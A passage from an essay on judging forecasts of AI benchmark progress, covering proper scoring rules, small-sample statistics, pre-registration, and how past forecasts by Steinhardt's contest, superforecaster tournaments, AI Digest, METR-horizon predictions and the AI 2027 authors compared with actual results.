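*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in reply that weighting does help when only one region matters, for instance if a forecast is good there and poor elsewhere. A safety team watching for sudden jumps may be in that position. It could publish a weighted score alongside the ordinary one, with the threshold fixed in advance. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes scores that emphasise extremes while still averaging over every event.

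### Why AI data give weak tests

Even with a proper score, it takes many outcomes to tell two good methods apart. If one method's average advantage is half the standard deviation of the score differences, a forecaster needs about 31 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the advantage is a fifth of the standard deviation, the forecaster needs nearly 200. METR's January re-estimates covered 14 models, fewer than either case requires.

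Calibration checks have the same weakness. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes. In a set of ten, eight or more outcomes will still fall inside their intervals about 17% of the time, so the forecaster would appear calibrated. A forecaster with correct intervals will see six or fewer outcomes fall inside about 12% of the time.

Overlapping forecast periods make a sample look larger than it is. Someone who issues a 12-month forecast every month for two years has 24 forecasts, but consecutive ones share 11 of their 12 months. If the correlation between forecasts in the score differences between two methods is proportional to their overlap, the 24 forecasts contain about as much information as two or three independent ones. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard comparison of two forecasting methods, allows for this by dividing the average score difference by a standard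 error that includes the correlation between neighbouring forecasts. With so few separate periods, however, that correlation is hard to estimate.

Adding benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because a model that does better than expected on one coding test will probably do better than expected on others. If forecast errors on 12 benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, their average is only as informative as about 1.4 independent errors.

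Choosing a method after seeing the results tends to make it look better than it is, just as picking record scores does for models. If eight equally good methods have independent errors in their average scores, the best of them will look about 1.4 standard errors better than a typical one. The winner of Epoch AI's backtest of eight curves also benefits from this luck, but less, because the curves' errors are correlated.

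### Registering the method before the models arrive

Pre-registration means publishing a dated description of the forecasting method and scoring rules before the outcomes exist. For a test of shrinkage, this description should give the formula for the trend line, the values of σ and τ or the way to calculate them, the baselines, and the score and its scale. It should also name the releases that will count, such as every flagship model from three companies in 2027. Future models make the best test set because nobody can have adjusted the method to fit them.

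Fixing forecasts in this way also makes the log score easier to interpret. Gneiting and Raftery note that when two forecasting rules are fully specified in advance, the difference between their log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the outcomes' likelihoods under the two rules. In the horizon example, the difference of 0.8 means the result was 2.2 times as likely under the raw forecast as under the shrunken one, which is weak evidence for the raw forecast. Four independent results equally favourable to it would raise the ratio to about 25.

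Pre-registration prevents forecasters from choosing a method after seeing the results, but it doesn't increase the number of models to test or make their errors independent. A test limited to outliers might take years to collect a dozen cases. The registered list should therefore include ordinary models, since a method that shrinks by the right amount should also do well on small residuals and on models below the trend line.

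The document also has to cover missing results. If METR hasn't retested a listed model by the deadline, the forecaster can void the forecast or score it at a later date, but must choose which beforehand. Otherwise they could drop a model once early results suggested their forecast was wrong.

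## How forecasts of AI benchmarks have turned out

Hardly any forecasts of AI benchmarks meet all of these standards, but several groups have published dated predictions and later compared them with the results. One of the earliest efforts was a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the website Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

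On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the best model reached about 68%. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks. They also somewhat underestimated progress at recognising actions in videos, and overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool a model.

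The MATH miss looked worse because Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, had its result published by its developers on the day the forecasts fell due, and because Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. But Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters who worked without that limit, had given about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, four years after Minerva's result.

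The next round of forecasts started from Minerva's score, and most forecasters did better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score. Their July 2022 median for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

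In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered similar questions. Most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

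| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Some of the superforecasters' pessimism came from old information. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile forecast for the top MATH score in 2024 was 55%, because they had not taken Minerva into account. The record passed 55% within a year.

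### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received 421 usable responses. Most respondents came through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the table's starting scores include o3 where it had set a record. The last column shows the predicted gain divided by the actual gain.

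| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Predicted gain / actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The five ratios average 100%, so the respondents judged the overall pace well but made large errors on some benchmarks.

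For Cybench, Epoch AI suggests that many respondents based their forecasts on how hard the problems looked instead of extending the existing trend. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents instead projected rapid gains almost to the benchmark's ceiling. The 87% forecast from Pimpale and colleagues' statistical method was wrong in nearly the same way.

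The results are less exact than they look. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. OSWorld's developers had also changed most of its tasks in July. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

About four in ten respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, and the share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That is close to perfect calibration, but the 684 intervals concern only five outcomes, so many would have missed at once if Cybench scores had risen a little faster.

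Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Both groups underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

### LiveCodeBench Pro and the 14% forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters since June 2025. In its fourth survey, in November and December 2025, it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

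GPT-5.2 passed the score forecast for 2030 within weeks, but by only about three problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the set contained 15 problems, so the forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, each of the four leading models had solved only one, though between them they had solved three different problems.

A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time. If four such models were tested and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is about 18%. GPT-5.2 was probably better than the panel expected, but its 33% score is a poor estimate of its true success rate. A forecaster estimating that rate should shrink the score considerably.

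That would not have helped with the question the panel answered. The benchmark's problems change over time, and scores may be lower on a later set, but the institute says the question will resolve to at least 33% regardless.

### Time horizons in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The table compares the median forecasts with what the 1.5 hours would become at METR's three doubling times from January, if 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons.

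| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Best 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Public | 3.0 h |
| Experts | 3.4 h |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 h |
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.7 h |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 h |
| Doubling every 89 days | 10.9 h |

All three groups' median forecasts were below the slowest extrapolation. The experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to the trend since 2019 and much slower than the trend since 2023. Measured in doublings, Mythos Preview achieved almost nine-tenths of the increase the experts expected, with more than seven months left.

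The starting point was also out of date. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 13 days before the survey opened, but METR had not yet published a horizon for it. A forecaster who knew that the starting value of 1.5 hours excluded the strongest model could have raised it. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, even a doubling every 196 days gives about eight hours by the end of December.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, made a similar error with 50% horizons. Her median forecast for the end of 2026, published on her blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January of that year, was 24 hours. Reaching that from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours would require a doubling about every five months, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly three and a half months.

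Five weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a corrected horizon of 12 hours. That was already more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative. She may well be right, but the 12-hour figure was one of METR's least precise measurements, and METR's old tasks can't reliably show whether any model has passed 24 hours.

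Forecasts of the ECI record came closer. Cotra's median for the end of 2026 was 169. A line rising 15 points a year from GPT-5's score reaches 171 by then, and Manifold prices in March implied a median of about 172. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so all three forecasts were two to five points too low. Epoch AI re-estimated the index in the meantime.

### How AI 2027's authors graded their scenario

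Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Progress could therefore be slower than in the scenario without contradicting their beliefs.

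The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared 15 numerical predictions from the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It estimated a pace multiplier for each, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, a third of the predicted pace.

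Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors thought these deserved less weight than measures of capability, so they averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories. This gave an overall pace of 58% to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

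Of the scenario's benchmark forecasts, the one for SWE-bench Verified overshot the most. The authors predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. For METR's 80% time horizon, the result depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the model behind the scenario.

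They also marked themselves down on their forecast of how much AI boosts AI research. Their estimate of the boost for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025, which implied almost no progress. A reply from the AI Futures Project explains that the original estimate was too high because METR had not yet published its trial of AI coding tools. The authors think the boost did grow during 2025, so the grade counts an error in the starting level as slow growth.

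In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the grade at about 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, up from 65%. On 10 November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates would put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. That claim covers only one part of the scenario and rests on METR's judgement about a single company, so it can't be treated as the next grade in the series.

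The authors had used the 65% to adjust their expectations, calculating that at that pace the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. Their timelines had already lengthened during 2025. But in April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. Two of the authors shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. In November, all of the authors brought their forecasts for an AI that could replace human researchers forward to 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of such updates but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier.

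### Experts, superforecasters, the public and simple rules

The 2022 tournament provides the broadest comparison between groups, with 38 resolved questions, although most were not about AI. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the extended trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Frontier AI scores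 do not fit either description, and a no-change forecast would have been badly wrong on every benchmark in AI Digest's survey.

Experts expected more AI progress than superforecasters in that tournament, and the institute's panel showed the same tendency in late 2025. By spring 2026 the order had reversed on the question of when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. No model had reached that horizon when they answered, so we can't yet tell which group was more accurate. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 are too close together to tell either, because the difference between 3.0 and 3.5 hours is much smaller than the error in a typical horizon measurement.

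Superforecasters were also the most optimistic group about AI's forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that their median date for AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench was 2028, earlier than the other groups' dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that AI had probably matched that score. The results do not show that AI has beaten it, which is what the groups were forecasting. If matching it counted, every group's date would have been too late.

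The parity claim is disputed for questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) finds that no leaderboard entry beat the price it was given, once the test accounts for the hundreds of entries. A forecaster could therefore rank near the top on these questions by copying the price.

### Slope, starting point or outlier

The 2022 MATH forecasts failed because one model, Minerva, scored 50.3%, far above the expected 12.7%. Shrinkage could not have helped before Minerva existed, and it would have made the next year's forecasts worse. Moving Minerva's score halfway back to the expected one would have put the starting point at 31.5%, but the record then rose to 69.6%. Forecasters who built on Minerva's score did well because it was a real jump.

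One forecast had the right starting point but predicted too large a gain. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* records a median of 76.3% for what appears to be the same 2023 question, with the middle half of the distribution between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was just below that range.

FrontierMath provides the strongest evidence for shrinking an outlier toward the trend. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. Among AI Digest's respondents, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low for those who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high for those who answered afterwards. A forecast three-quarters of the way from the earlier median to the later one would have been almost exactly right.

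A retest gives nearly the same fraction. In Epoch AI's own evaluations, o3's highest score was about 18.7%, which keeps 76% of the jump from 2% to 24%. The two organisations tested o3 differently, so the difference in scores is not purely measurement noise, and the close match between the fractions is partly luck. Still, keeping three-quarters of the jump would have improved the forecast, while ignoring o3 would have made it much worse. Epoch AI's writer made the larger error in the other direction. In May 2025 he expected the record to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he now thinks he put too much weight on o3's jump.

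Most of the other large errors came from the slope of the trend. The panel's and Cotra's forecasts of time horizons assumed progress would be slower than it was, while the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified assumed it would be faster. Shrinking one model's score toward the trend does not correct the slope. Damping the trend would have helped on SWE-bench Verified, where the actual gain was 56% of the predicted gain, but it would have made the forecasts for Cybench and time horizons worse.

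### The misses that people remember

A search for notable AI forecasts turns up mostly the ones that failed. The panel's 14% forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro became well known because GPT-5.2 passed it so quickly, but the panel also answered many other questions. A fairer sample includes every benchmark question in a survey. In Steinhardt's first year, three forecasts were too low and one was too high. In the 2022 tournament, all four AI outcomes exceeded what most participants expected. In AI Digest's survey, the two largest underestimates came alongside one clear overestimate and two near hits. Underestimates are more common than overestimates in this sample, but by a much smaller margin in the forecasts made for 2025.

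Cotra's review of her 2026 forecasts shows why it helps to check all of them. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but a run of new proofs in August seemed to prove her wrong. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that case was more ambiguous than she had thought. It led her to score all ten of her qualitative forecasts, and she found misses in both directions. For 2025, she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

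The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, keeps a complete list of its past predictions. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it lists 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The predictions cover more than benchmarks, and the report's own staff grade them. The 48% hit rate is also hard to interpret because the predictions came without probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes only bold predictions could still be wrong half the time.

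A forecast that lands close to the result can also mislead. The final median on Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) was 95% for the end of 2024, and the result was 94.8%. The question had been open since December 2021, and by the time it closed, forecasters could see almost all of the relevant scores. The accuracy of a forecast made in the last weeks doesn't show how well the same people could forecast three years ahead.

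Together, these surveys and contests include fewer than 20 resolved benchmark outcomes with a clear forecast made months in advance, and six of those are for MATH and MMLU. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so there are even fewer independent tests. That is too few to tell whether experts or superforecasters predict AI benchmarks better, or whether either group beats a well-chosen trend line. The surveys also seldom record whether a forecaster discounted an outlying model, so o3's effect on the FrontierMath forecasts is the only close test of shrinkage among them.

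AI Digest's 2026 survey will add several results at the end of December, including the ECI record and METR's doubling time. In March, prices on Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* implied a median of about 3.9 months. The market's rules allow a switch to a new METR task suite if it is a clear successor and equally difficult at the same task lengths. METR changed its tasks in November, so traders may have to argue about whether the new ones qualify before the forecasts can be scored.
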